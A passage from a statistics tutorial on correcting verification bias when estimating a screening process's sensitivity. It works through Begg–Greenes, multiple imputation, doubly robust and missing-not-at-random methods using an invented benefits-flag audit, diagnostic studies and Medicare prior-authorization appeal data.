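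### Splitting the flags into groups

An agency can relax the assumption if it knows what else influenced which cases were checked. In another invented version of the example, the agency ignores the appeals and has its panel audit 275 of the 900 upheld flags. It expects more trouble with complex claims, so it audits half of those and a quarter of the simple ones, choosing at random within each type.

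| Upheld flags | Total | Audited | Wrong among audited | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex claims | 200 | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Simple claims | 700 | 175 | 3 | 12 |
| Both, added up | 900 | 275 | 33 | 72 |

An analyst who ignored the type of claim would find 33 wrong flags among 275, or 12%, and apply that rate to all 900, which gives 108 misses and a capture rate of 43% (80/188). Working within each type gives 72 misses and a capture rate of 53% (80/152).

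The pooled figure is wrong because complex claims make up 36% of the audited flags but only 22% of the upheld ones, and reviewers miss more wrong flags among them. Both differences have to be present to cause the error. If the panel had audited the same fraction of each type, or if wrong flags had been equally common in both, pooling would have been fine apart from chance. (With no correction at all, the capture rate would be 80/113, or 71%.)

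For any number of groups, or strata, the corrected sensitivity is

$$\widehat{Se}=\frac{\sum_k n_{1k}\,\hat p_{1k}}{\sum_k\left(n_{1k}\,\hat p_{1k}+n_{0k}\,\hat p_{0k}\right)}$$

where $n_{1k}$ and $n_{0k}$ are the numbers of positives and negatives in stratum $k$, and $\hat p_{1k}$ and $\hat p_{0k}$ are the shares of verified cases among them that have the condition. The agency doesn't need to split its 80 correct overturns by type to get the overall rate, since the panel checked every overturned flag. Splitting them would give it a separate capture rate for each type, though, and that might be more useful to a manager than the average.

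The MAR assumption now only has to hold within strata. The panel can favour complex claims to any degree, as long as wrong flags among upheld complex claims are no more likely to be audited than right ones.

Each stratum needs some verified cases, and the number of strata grows quickly. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a prostate cancer study in which each man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test. Three tests with two results each give eight strata. The study protocol called for a biopsy if any test was positive, so men with three negative results should never have had one.

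Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his MRI scan picked up a lesion that the radiologist had not scored as positive. Another 220 men with three negative results had no biopsy, so the correction assigns his result to all of them. Sensitivity hardly changed, which suggests that he had no significant cancer. If he had, the correction would have added 220 missed cases. Day and colleagues point out that the method can't work if nobody in that stratum is verified, and they cite advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

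### Many recorded facts at once

With ten case types and twenty reviewers, an agency would have 200 strata for its upheld flags alone, many of them with no checked flags. Logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several facts, can replace the table. The analyst fits the model to the verified cases, using the test result and the other recorded facts to predict whether a case has the condition. The model then supplies a probability $\hat p_i$ for every case, verified or not, and

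$$\widehat{Se}=\frac{\sum_i T_i\,\hat p_i}{\sum_i\hat p_i}$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities for the cases that tested positive, and the denominator adds them up for everyone.

If all the facts are categories and the model includes every combination of them, it gives the same result as the stratified table. A simpler model can handle thin strata by assuming some regularity, for example that complexity raises the odds of a wrong flag by the same factor whichever reviewer upheld it. The model can also include facts measured on a scale, such as the algorithm's score. The estimate will be off if the assumed regularity doesn't hold.

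When Arifin and Yusof added age (under 60 or not) to the heart-scan analysis, sensitivity rose from 81.9% to 84.0% and negative predictive value rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. So the patients with negative scans who had angiography were, as a group, at an age when disease is more common. Both changes are small compared with the interval for sensitivity, which still runs from 70% to 94%.

Alonzo describes a second approach, which models the chance of verification instead of the disease and weights each verified case by the inverse of that chance. In the invented audit, complex claims get a weight of 2 and simple ones a weight of 4, so the estimate is again $30\times2+3\times4=72$ misses. Weighting fails if the model of verification is wrong, just as prediction fails if the model of the disease is wrong.

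*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two models and need only one of them to be right. They add up the predicted probabilities for all cases, then add the prediction errors among the verified cases, each multiplied by its weight. If an analyst ignored complexity and predicted a 12% chance of error for every upheld flag, the predictions would add up to 108 misses. They imply 12 wrong flags among the 100 audited complex claims, but the panel found 30, so the error is +18, or +36 after multiplying by the weight of 2. They imply 21 among the 175 audited simple claims, but the panel found 3, so the error is −18, or −72 after multiplying by the weight of 4. The total is $108+36-72=72$, which is correct even though the predictions ignored complexity.

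The estimate is also correct when the weights are wrong, as long as the predictions are right for each type, because the errors among audited claims then cancel within each type. Alonzo and Pepe, who developed these estimators for diagnostic tests, recommend the doubly robust version for this reason. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing verdict many times, is another common choice when there are many facts to include. None of these methods can adjust for a fact that nobody recorded.

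### What the oversight log must record

De Groot and colleagues warn that extending the Begg–Greenes method beyond a single test result requires exact knowledge of the reasons and patterns behind the verification. Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise researchers to plan for this before a study starts, by keeping track of why verdicts are missing and by collecting extra information such as signs, symptoms and further test results. For an agency that reviews flags, the equivalent is a log with an entry for every flag, including the ones that nobody checks. At a minimum, each entry needs the reviewer's decision and four other things:

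- **The algorithm's score.** Flags that only just crossed the threshold may be wrong more often, and a supervisor looking for doubtful cases may pick them out first.
- **The type of case**, in categories fine enough to separate claims that differ in difficulty.
- **The reviewer**, because reviewers differ in how much they miss and perhaps in how often anyone checks them.
- **The reason for any check**, such as an appeal, a random draw, a complaint or a supervisor's suspicion.

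Unlike the other three, the reason for checking can't be a predictor in the regression, because unchecked flags don't have one. But the analyst can use it to identify which facts the model has to include, and to separate random draws from checks that somebody chose to make. If supervisors check upheld flags whenever the claimant has a disability, for instance, the log needs a field for disability. For random draws, the log should also record each flag's chance of selection.

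The agency should record each claim's score, type and reviewer when the reviewer makes the decision, and should not revise the values used for the correction after an audit. If a panel relabeled simple claims as complex whenever it discovered a complication, audited claims would have labels based on the panel's findings while unaudited claims kept their original labels, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

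With such a log, an analyst can first compare checked and unchecked flags on each recorded fact. If the checked flags have lower scores, for example, the model should include the score. The comparison will also show gaps, such as a reviewer whose upheld flags no one has checked. A regression will still produce a figure for that reviewer, but only by assuming that they resemble their colleagues, so it would be better to check some of their flags first.

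## Multiple imputation of the missing verdicts

The Begg–Greenes correction works on totals, so it estimates that 72 of the 900 upheld flags in the invented audit were wrong without identifying which ones. Multiple imputation works case by case. A computer fills in a plausible verdict for every flag that nobody checked, calculates the capture rate as if the panel had examined every flag, and then repeats the process with different plausible verdicts. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread reflects how much uncertainty the missing verdicts add.

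The purpose of multiple imputation is to avoid throwing away observations that researchers do have. *Missing covariate data in medical research* (2010) gives this answer to the concern that imputation is making up data. An unverified patient still has a test result, an age and a list of symptoms, and a complete-case analysis discards all of them.

### Filling in the verdicts

The analyst first fits a model to the verified cases, usually a logistic regression that predicts the truth from the recorded facts. The regression version of Begg–Greenes starts in the same way, but it stops at the predicted probabilities. Multiple imputation continues:

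1. The computer draws a new set of coefficients at random from the range that the verified cases support.
2. It uses those coefficients to calculate a probability for every unverified case.
3. It draws a verdict for each one. A flag with a 30% probability of being wrong comes out as wrong three times in ten.
4. It calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed data in the ordinary way.
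5. It repeats steps 1 to 4, typically dozens of times.

In symbols, let $\hat\beta$ be the fitted coefficients, $\hat V$ their estimated covariance matrix and $x_i$ the recorded facts about case $i$. In round $m$ the computer draws

$$\beta^{(m)}\sim N(\hat\beta,\hat V),\qquad D_i^{(m)}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(p_i^{(m)}\big),\qquad \log\frac{p_i^{(m)}}{1-p_i^{(m)}}=x_i^{\top}\beta^{(m)}$$

Step 1 is easy to leave out, but it matters a lot when the verified cases include few misses. In the invented audit, the panel found 3 wrong flags among 175 simple claims, or 1.7%. True rates of 1% and 4% could both plausibly have produced that result, and they would mean about 5 and 21 wrong flags among the 525 unaudited simple claims. A program that used 1.7% in every round would impute about 9 wrong flags, give or take 3. Redrawing the rate each round widens that margin to 6.

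Naaktgeboren and colleagues mention that it is common to create 10 or more completed data sets. Arifin and Yusof follow a rule of thumb that the number should equal the percentage of incomplete cases, so they created 85 for the heart-scan data. They got a sensitivity of 80.3%, close to the Begg–Greenes figure. The invented audit needs 63 by that rule, because 625 of its 1,000 flags have no verdict.

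### Pooling the results with Rubin's rules

These five invented draws for the 625 unaudited flags are enough to show the arithmetic. The misses in the fourth column include the 33 that the panel found, and each capture rate is 80 divided by the sum of 80 and the misses.

| Data set | Complex claims imputed wrong (of 100) | Simple claims imputed wrong (of 525) | All misses | Capture rate | Variance |
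|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 11 | 71 | 53.0% | 0.00165 |
| 2 | 34 | 17 | 84 | 48.8% | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 23 | 5 | 61 | 56.7% | 0.00174 |
| 4 | 35 | 9 | 77 | 51.0% | 0.00159 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 67 | 54.4% | 0.00169 |

The last column gives the usual variance of a proportion, $Q(1-Q)/n$, where $Q$ is the capture rate and $n$ is the number of wrong flags. It measures how much the rate would vary by chance from one batch of flags to another, even if the panel checked every flag.

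The statistician Donald Rubin devised the standard rules for combining such results. With $M$ data sets, estimates $Q_m$ and variances $U_m$, they are

$$\bar Q=\frac1M\sum_m Q_m\qquad \bar U=\frac1M\sum_m U_m\qquad B=\frac1{M-1}\sum_m (Q_m-\bar Q)^2$$

$$T=\bar U+\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)B\qquad \nu=(M-1)\left[1+\frac{\bar U}{(1+1/M)\,B}\right]^2$$

$\bar Q$ is the final estimate and $T$ is its total variance. $\bar U$ is the average variance within the data sets, and $B$ is the variance between them, which exists only because verdicts are missing. The factor $1+1/M$ adjusts for the limited number of data sets. The 95% interval is $\bar Q$ plus or minus $\sqrt T$ times a multiplier from the $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

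Here $\bar Q$ is 52.8%, $\bar U$ is 0.00164 and $B$ is 0.00094, so $T$ is $0.00164+1.2\times0.00094=0.00277$. The standard error is 5.3 percentage points. With 24 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.06, and the interval runs from 42% to 64%. About two fifths of the total variance comes from the missing verdicts.

### Why one best guess is not enough

If an analyst gave each unaudited flag its single most likely verdict, the capture rate in the invented audit would be 71%, the same as with no correction. The most likely verdict is always "right", because even upheld flags on complex claims are wrong only 30% of the time, so the completed table would contain only the 33 misses that the panel found.

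Drawing one random verdict per flag avoids that bias, but the estimate still looks too precise. Data set 1 gives 53% with an interval of 45% to 61%, which is 16 points wide instead of 22. The variance formula counts all 151 wrong flags in that data set as observed, although the panel confirmed only 113 of them and the computer drew the other 38. Another draw might have given 49% or 57%. Making several data sets shows how much the estimate varies between draws, and $B$ adds this variation to the interval.

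### The dispute over Harel and Zhou's claim

Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation for verification bias in 2006. According to Day and colleagues, Harel and Zhou compared five versions of it with the Begg–Greenes correction, using simulated data and real examples from liver disease and breast cancer. They concluded that Begg–Greenes underestimates sensitivity and overestimates specificity compared with multiple imputation, even when verification is random within each test result.

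This was a surprising claim, because random verification within each test result is the very situation that Begg and Greenes designed their correction for. An imputation model whose only predictor is the test result also has nothing to work with except the disease rates among verified positives and verified negatives, and Begg–Greenes uses the same two rates. The random draws add noise around them, but the noise largely averages out. (It doesn't cancel completely. The average of several ratios differs slightly from the ratio at the average, which is why the five data sets above give 52.8% and Begg–Greenes gives 52.6%.)

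Hanley and colleagues objected to the claim. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008) then showed, in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, that the two methods produce similar results, and attributed the reported difference to a computational error. This removed the argument that imputation is more accurate in simple cases. Imputation still has practical advantages, because analysts can use ordinary formulas on each completed data set and most statistical software can do the imputing.

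### Simulations on 1,292 thrombosis patients

De Groot and colleagues had left open which method works better when verification follows a more complicated pattern. They tested this in *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011), using existing data on 1,292 patients examined for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Because the data included the reference result, they could first calculate the true accuracy. They then deleted reference results under various rules and in varying numbers, and compared each method's estimate with the value from the complete data. Their Begg–Greenes corrections used either one test result or two.

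Both methods adjusted the accuracy measures correctly when the rule behind the deletions was known, but the paper recommends multiple imputation when the rule is complex or unknown.

The case for imputation is stronger when the pattern of missing verdicts is complex than when it is unknown. If doctors choose patients for verification on the basis of age, symptoms and three earlier tests, a Begg–Greenes table soon has too few patients in its cells. Naaktgeboren and colleagues prefer imputation to weighting because it handles several factors more easily. But if nobody knows why some patients went unverified, the analyst can only include every recorded fact and hope that the real reasons are among them. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, notes that imputation has proved more robust than correction methods in small samples and when many verdicts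 are missing, but that analysts need to know the pattern behind the missing verdicts to build a correct imputation model.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues expect imputation to be less biased than a complete-case analysis, even if the data lack some of the relevant facts. That is probably true, but a complete-case analysis is easy to improve on. In the appeals version of the invented example, imputation would give roughly the same 21% as Begg–Greenes and could be just as far from the truth.

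### Needle tests for breast cancer

In fine needle aspiration, a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a thin needle and a specialist examines them for cancer. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, applied both corrections to this test. The reference standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Leaving out unclear and insufficient samples, there were 1,613 lumps:

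| | Cancer on histology | No cancer on histology | No histology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 803 | 1 | 38 | 842 |
| Test negative | 24 | 115 | 632 | 771 |

The uncorrected sensitivity was 97%. For lumps without histology, this estimate relied on the result of 18 months of follow-up scans, if available. The Begg–Greenes correction lowered the sensitivity to 86%. Multiple imputation gave 87%, using 38 completed data sets. The imputation model included the needle test result, the patient's age, the size, side and position of the lump, and the radiologist's rating of how suspicious it looked.

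The two corrected figures agree closely, but both assume that negatives without histology had cancer about as often as negatives with it, and there is good reason to doubt this. Of the 139 negatives with histology, 24 (17%) had cancer, so Begg–Greenes assigns 109 cancers to the 632 without it. The sensitivity of 87% from imputation implies that it assigned around 100. But 472 of those 632 lumps had follow-up, which found only one cancer, when a rate of 17% would have meant about 80.

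Follow-up is less reliable than histology, but El Chamieh and colleagues assume elsewhere that it detects 80% to 90% of cancers. It would have to miss nearly all of them for the 17% to be correct. A more likely explanation is that doctors sent a lump for histology when something about it worried them. They based that decision partly on the physical examination, but El Chamieh and colleagues didn't have the clinical data. The imputation model therefore left out one of the reasons for verification, and the test's true sensitivity is probably higher than either corrected estimate.

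### Prostate screening and the choice of model

The PROSTAGRAM study, to which Day and colleagues applied the stratified Begg–Greenes method, illustrates a different difficulty. It had 403 men with complete test results, but only 166 had a biopsy and only 16 of those had significant cancer. Of the other 237 men, 220 had tested negative on MRI, ultrasound and PSA, and 17 had tested positive on at least one of them but withdrew before the biopsy. Day and colleagues imputed the missing results 100 times with a standard logistic regression and 100 times with a penalised one. These are the results for MRI:

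| | Complete-case | Begg–Greenes | Standard imputation | Penalised imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with cancer | 16 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 50.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |

All three corrections raise specificity by about 28 points, but sensitivity depends on the model because one or two cancers are enough to change it. Begg–Greenes gave the 220 men with three negative tests the biopsy result of the one such man who had a biopsy. The standard imputation model instead assumed that each test multiplies the odds of cancer by a fixed factor, so a man with three negative tests still has a small chance of cancer. Over 220 men, those chances add up. MRI missed every cancer added this way, and about one extra is enough to explain the drop in sensitivity to 82.2%.

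Day and colleagues tried the penalised model because standard logistic regression tends to exaggerate associations when there are few cases. A common guideline is to have at least 10 cases with the condition for each predictor, and they had 16 for three predictors. The penalty they used, Firth's correction, shrinks the coefficients towards zero. In a model with no predictors, it amounts to adding half a patient to each outcome, so 0 cancers in 5 patients gives an estimate of 8% (0.5/6) rather than zero.

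With the penalised model, none of the 237 men received an imputed cancer, which is odd. About one in ten of the biopsied men had cancer, so in most data sets random draws should have produced one or two cancers among the 17 men who tested positive and withdrew. Drawing none in 100 rounds would be extraordinarily unlikely. Firth's correction also tends to raise very small probabilities rather than push them to zero. Day and colleagues describe random draws, but the published figures match the result of giving each man his most likely verdict. Their general advice to use a penalised model when cases are scarce is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly.

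The listed procedure also fits the model once and reuses the same coefficients in every round, so the intervals leave out much of the uncertainty in using one man's biopsy result to impute results for 220 others.

### An imputation model for upheld flags

In the invented benefits example the panel checked every overturned flag, so only the upheld flags need a model. A reasonable one is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag } i \text{ is wrong})}{P(\text{flag } i \text{ is right})}=\alpha+f(\text{score}_i)+\gamma_{\text{type}(i)}+\delta\, z_i+u_{\text{reviewer}(i)}$$

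where $f$ is a curve or a set of score bands, $\gamma$ depends on the type of claim, $z_i$ stands for other recorded facts, such as the reviewer's caseload that day or whether the claimant sent in new evidence, and $u$ is an adjustment for the reviewer. If an agency has unchecked overturned flags as well, it should either model them separately or include the reviewer's decision as a predictor. Leaving the decision out would make the imputed verdicts unrelated to it, apart from what the other predictors capture, and would distort the capture rate.

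The model should include any variable that helps predict which flags are wrong, especially if it also influenced which flags somebody checked, and any variable the agency will later use to compare groups. If an analyst leaves out claim type and imputes every unaudited flag at the overall rate of 12%, adding the panel's findings gives 42 misses among complex claims and 66 among simple ones. Including claim type changes the estimates to 60 and 12. A manager who relied on the first model would send help to the reviewers of simple claims, even though five in six misses are in complex ones.

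The number of known misses limits how many predictors the model can include, though. The panel found 33 misses, or wrong flags among the upheld claims it audited, and the guideline of 10 per predictor would allow about three coefficients. An agency with so few has to choose its predictors from what it knows about how claims go wrong. A penalised model would let it include slightly more.

Log entries may also be incomplete. *Missing covariate data in medical research* used thrombosis data to simulate a predictor missing for some patients. It compared three ways of handling the problem by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Imputing the missing values gave an unbiased 0.88, using only complete records gave 0.77, and dropping the incomplete predictor gave 0.65. An agency with incomplete logs can impute the missing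 entries and verdicts together by *chained equations*, which El Chamieh and colleagues used. This method fills in each incomplete variable from all the others and cycles through them repeatedly.

### Differences between reviewers

Suppose that, on average, 12% of the flags a reviewer upholds are wrong, and that the panel has audited 4 flags upheld by one reviewer and found no errors. A model that ignores who reviewed each flag gives this reviewer's other upheld flags a 12% chance of being wrong, while a model with a separate coefficient for each reviewer puts the chance at practically zero because of those 4 audits.

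A *multilevel* model falls in between. It treats the reviewer adjustments $u$ as draws from a common distribution, usually normal with mean zero, and estimates from the data how widely reviewers differ. If that spread gives the office average the weight of about 20 audited flags, the reviewer with no errors in 4 gets an estimate of 10% (2.4/24). One with 8 errors in 40 gets 17% (10.4/60), not far from that person's own record of 20%.

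For an unaudited reviewer, each round should draw a new adjustment from the whole distribution. That reviewer's imputed misses will then vary a lot between data sets, which increases $B$ and widens the interval. An ordinary regression without reviewer terms would leave out this uncertainty. The multilevel model still assumes that unaudited reviewers resemble the audited ones, which could be badly wrong if, say, the panel skips the most senior staff because everyone trusts them.

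These estimates are suitable for calculating the agency's capture rate but not for judging individual reviewers, because an estimate based on few audits depends heavily on other reviewers' results. The 10% for the reviewer with 4 audited flags mostly reflects what colleagues did.

### Why the algorithm's score can mislead

The score may be a weaker predictor than it seems, because it comes from the same algorithm whose mistakes the model has to predict. A flag with a high score ought to be right more often, but if the algorithm misreads a duplicated income record as undeclared earnings, it may give an honest claimant a very high score.

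Imputation is riskiest at scores where nobody has checked any flags. Suppose the algorithm flags claims that score above 70 out of 100, and supervisors have checked upheld flags only between 70 and 80, where flags are most doubtful. They find that 12% of flags near 70 are wrong and 6% of those near 80. A logistic regression that extrapolates this trend predicts about 2% at a score of 95, so it would impute about 6 misses among 300 upheld flags with scores around 95. If duplicated records have made a fifth of those flags wrong, the true number is 60. Imputing more data sets wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all rely on the same extrapolation.

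Reviewers complicate the relationship further, because they may defer to a high score and because wrong flags with high scores may be harder to spot anyway. In the face recognition experiment, the share of false matches that volunteers missed was about two and a half times as large at the strictest setting as at the loosest. If the share missed rises by a similar factor from low to high scores, flags with high scores could be wrong half as often and still yield about a quarter more misses per flag. A slope estimated from all flags, or taken from the algorithm's own validation report, would then have the wrong sign for upheld flags.

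The score is still worth including, because it often influences which flags people check. The agency should enter it in bands or as a flexible curve, estimate its effect from upheld flags only, and make sure the panel has examined some flags in every band, including the highest.

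## When checking depends on whether the reviewer was wrong

In the invented benefits example, the Begg–Greenes correction and multiple imputation both use the 30 appeals to estimate a capture rate of about 21%. They assume that wrongly flagged claimants are as likely to appeal as correctly flagged claimants with the same recorded facts.

The chance that someone checks a flag probably depends on whether the flag is wrong, because an appeal takes effort and people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The missing verdicts would then be missing not at random (MNAR). Statisticians have methods for this situation, but they either give a very wide range of answers or need information from outside the data.

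### Why appeals, complaints and incident reports are selective

Welfare advisers make wrong flags even more likely to reach the panel, because they encourage claimants with strong cases to appeal and discourage those with weak ones. But some claimants don't know that they can appeal, can't follow the letter or are too ill to respond. If the algorithm makes more mistakes about these people, wrong flags could be less likely than right ones to reach the panel.

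Recording more facts, such as each claimant's language, helps with some of this, but no log records whether claimants know that they were honest.

Complaints work in much the same way, since somebody has to notice a problem and think it worth raising. Incident reports are more extreme, because staff file them only when they discover an error. If the agency had 10 incident reports instead of 30 appeals, every verified upheld flag would be wrong, and the Begg–Greenes estimate would be that all 900 were wrong. Such reports can establish only a minimum number of misses.

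### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Published data from the large appeals system for Medicare Advantage show the difficulty. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people on Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people over 65. The insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. A denied request resembles an upheld flag because the patient goes without the treatment unless somebody challenges the decision, and hardly anyone re-examines unchallenged denials.

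KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full counts. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

Of the denials that were appealed, 80.7% were overturned, but this doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. Only 11.5% of denials were appealed, so the overturned ones make up about 9% of the total. If we count every overturned denial as wrong, the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 9% to 98%, because nobody appealed the other 88.5%.

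A high overturn rate may partly mean that only people with strong cases appeal. KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorization for only a few services. These are for 2022, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Service | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned |
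|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment has by far the highest success rate on appeal but the lowest share of denials overturned. We can't tell from either column where wrong denials are most common. Reviewers may judge equipment requests badly while few patients think a walker is worth an appeal, or they may judge them well and patients appeal only the most obvious mistakes.

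Wrong denials can be much less common in a random sample than among appealed cases. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials, drawn within groups by insurer size, from those that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the eligible cases, and physicians examined the medical records where necessary. The report estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. Applying that rate to all denials, as Begg–Greenes would, overestimates the share of wrong ones about sixfold.

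The two percentages are also based on different definitions of a wrong decision. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor sends in a document missing from the original request. In that case, the denial may have been reasonable when the insurer made it. The HHS Office of Inspector General couldn't tell whether the regulator would consider all the denials in its 13% improper, because guidance on insurers' own clinical criteria was too vague.

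KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives more recent figures. It covers the largest insurers in 2025, the first year for which a new federal rule made them post such statistics on their websites. Appeals of standard (non-urgent) requests succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024, which covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and also includes urgent requests.

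The rule doesn't require insurers to post the number of appeals, so readers can't work out even the minimum share of denials that were wrong. An insurer that reports 0% doesn't have to say whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. Medicare Advantage is also the only one of the three markets where an appeal the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested this may encourage insurers to take the first appeal more seriously. If so, some of the gap between 67% and 43% comes from how insurers handle appeals rather than from how often they wrongly deny requests.

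### Zhou's ratio

In 1993 Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes correction to MNAR data by adding a ratio that measures how selective the checking is. Arifin and Yusof define it as the probability of verification for patients with the disease divided by the probability for patients without it, among patients with the same test result. The ratio is $k_1$ for patients who test positive and $k_0$ for those who test negative.

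The agency's panel checked every overturned flag, so $k_1$ is 1 and only $k_0$ matters. Call it $k$. It is the chance that somebody checks a miss, divided by the chance that somebody checks a correctly upheld flag. If $m$ of the $n_0$ upheld flags are misses, and the panel saw $s_0$ of the misses and $r_0$ of the correctly upheld flags, then

$$k=\frac{s_0/m}{r_0/(n_0-m)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{n_0\,s_0}{s_0+k\,r_0}=\frac{900\times10}{10+20k}$$

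The table shows what different values of $k$ would mean for the 900 upheld flags and 30 appeals:

| $k$ | Misses | Share of misses appealed | Share of correctly upheld flags appealed | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 15% |
| 1 | 300 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 21% |
| 2 | 180 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 31% |
| 5 | 82 | 12% | 2.4% | 49% |
| 10 | 43 | 23% | 2.3% | 65% |
| 22 | 20 | 50% | 2.3% | 80% |

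At $k=1$ the method gives the Begg–Greenes answer. The last row is process A from the earlier comparison, and process B has a $k$ of about 0.9. Both processes fit the agency's records, so the records provide no evidence for one value of $k$ over the other.

The middle columns are useful because people may find a percentage easier to judge than a ratio. A manager may have no opinion about whether $k$ is 5 or 10, but may doubt that nearly a quarter of wrongly refused claimants appeal.

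When some positives are also unverified, the full formula is

$$\widehat{Se}=\frac{n_1\frac{s_1}{s_1+k_1r_1}}{n_1\frac{s_1}{s_1+k_1r_1}+n_0\frac{s_0}{s_0+k_0r_0}}$$

(Anyone who looks up the method in Alonzo should know that his article prints the second ratio using the probability of *not* being verified, which would need a different formula. It also states that the method reduces to Begg–Greenes whenever the two ratios are equal. In fact both have to be 1. In the chest pain study, setting both to 2 gives a sensitivity of 29% instead of 24%.)

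### A rough value of k from Medicare

The ratio is rarely known, but the Medicare figures for 2019 allow a rough estimate. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 13% of denials were wrong by its standard, and that insurers had reversed about 3 of those 13 percentage points within three months, mostly after appeals. Insurers had reversed every appealed wrong denial in the sample, so at most about 23% of wrong denials led to an appeal (3/13). According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of all denials that year. Subtracting the 3 percentage points for wrong denials leaves 4.5 for the 87% of denials that were right, so people appealed about 5% of right denials. Dividing 23% by 5% gives a $k$ of about 4.5.

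If we instead count every successful appeal as a wrong denial, wrong denials make up at least 6 of the 7.5 percentage points. If 13% of all denials were wrong, appeals would cover 46% of the wrong denials and less than 2% of the right ones, and $k$ would be about 27.

These calculations combine one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them, so neither is precise. Both put $k$ well above 1, which supports the suspicion that people with good cases appeal more. But the capture rate in the benefits example still varies widely, from 47% with a $k$ of 4.5 to 83% with a $k$ of 27. An agency would also need a reason to think its claimants behave like Medicare patients, whose doctors often appeal for them.

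### Different groups of claimants

A single ratio can mislead when some people find it much harder to appeal than others. Suppose the agency's log records whether each claimant has an adviser, and that the 900 upheld flags divide as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| Upheld flags | Misses | Misses appealed | Correctly upheld | Correctly upheld, appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 40 | 8 (20%) | 360 | 18 (5%) |
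| No adviser | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Total | 140 | 10 (7.1%) | 760 | 20 (2.6%) |

In both groups, claimants with wrong flags are four times as likely to appeal as those with correct flags. The overall ratio is only 2.7 because most misses involve people without advisers, who rarely appeal. An analyst who correctly believed that $k$ was 4 but applied it to the totals would estimate 100 misses. Applying it within each group gives the true figure of 140, which lowers the estimated capture rate from 44% to 36%.

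The same numbers show that adding recorded facts to a correction that assumes MAR can make the estimate worse. Begg–Greenes gives 300 misses on the totals and 373 when the data are split by adviser, which is even further from 140. More detailed records improve a correction if they explain why somebody checked a flag, but here people checked mainly because the claimant had a good case.

### The test ignorance region

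If an agency doesn't want to assume anything about $k$, it can calculate every answer consistent with its records. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed this in 2003 as a "global sensitivity analysis" and called the resulting set of values the test ignorance region.

Suppose $u_1$ positives and $u_0$ negatives are unverified, and that an unknown number of each, $a$ and $b$, have the disease. As Alonzo sets it out,

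$$Se=\frac{s_1+a}{s_1+a+s_0+b}\qquad Sp=\frac{r_0+u_0-b}{r_0+u_0-b+r_1+u_1-a}$$

The region consists of all the pairs that result from letting $a$ run from 0 to $u_1$ and $b$ from 0 to $u_0$.

In the benefits example, every overturned flag has a verdict, so the only unknown is $b$, the number of wrong flags among the 870 unverified ones. As $b$ rises from 0 to 870, the capture rate falls from 89% to 8% (the limits given earlier) and the specificity from 98% to 50%.

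The complete-case capture rate of 89% is therefore the highest value possible, and the specificity of 50% is the lowest. The first is correct only if none of the 870 unverified flags were wrong, and the second only if all of them were, so an agency that published both would be contradicting itself. Each figure is just possible on its own, but the pair lies outside the region.

In the chest pain study by Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, sensitivity is lowest, at 10% (43/437), if none of the 30 unverified positives and all of the 379 unverified negatives had coronary disease. It is highest, at 83% (73/88), in the opposite case. Specificity could range from 26% to 98%. The complete-case sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 65% fall within those ranges, but Alonzo's plot of the possible pairs shows that they can't both be true, because a sensitivity of 74% would require a specificity of at least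 91%.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend the region as a check on complete-case figures. If those figures fall outside it, the verdicts can't plausibly be missing completely at random, and the analyst should apply a correction. But passing the check is weak evidence, because the region is usually large. In the heart-scan data, sensitivity could be anything from 14% to nearly 100%.

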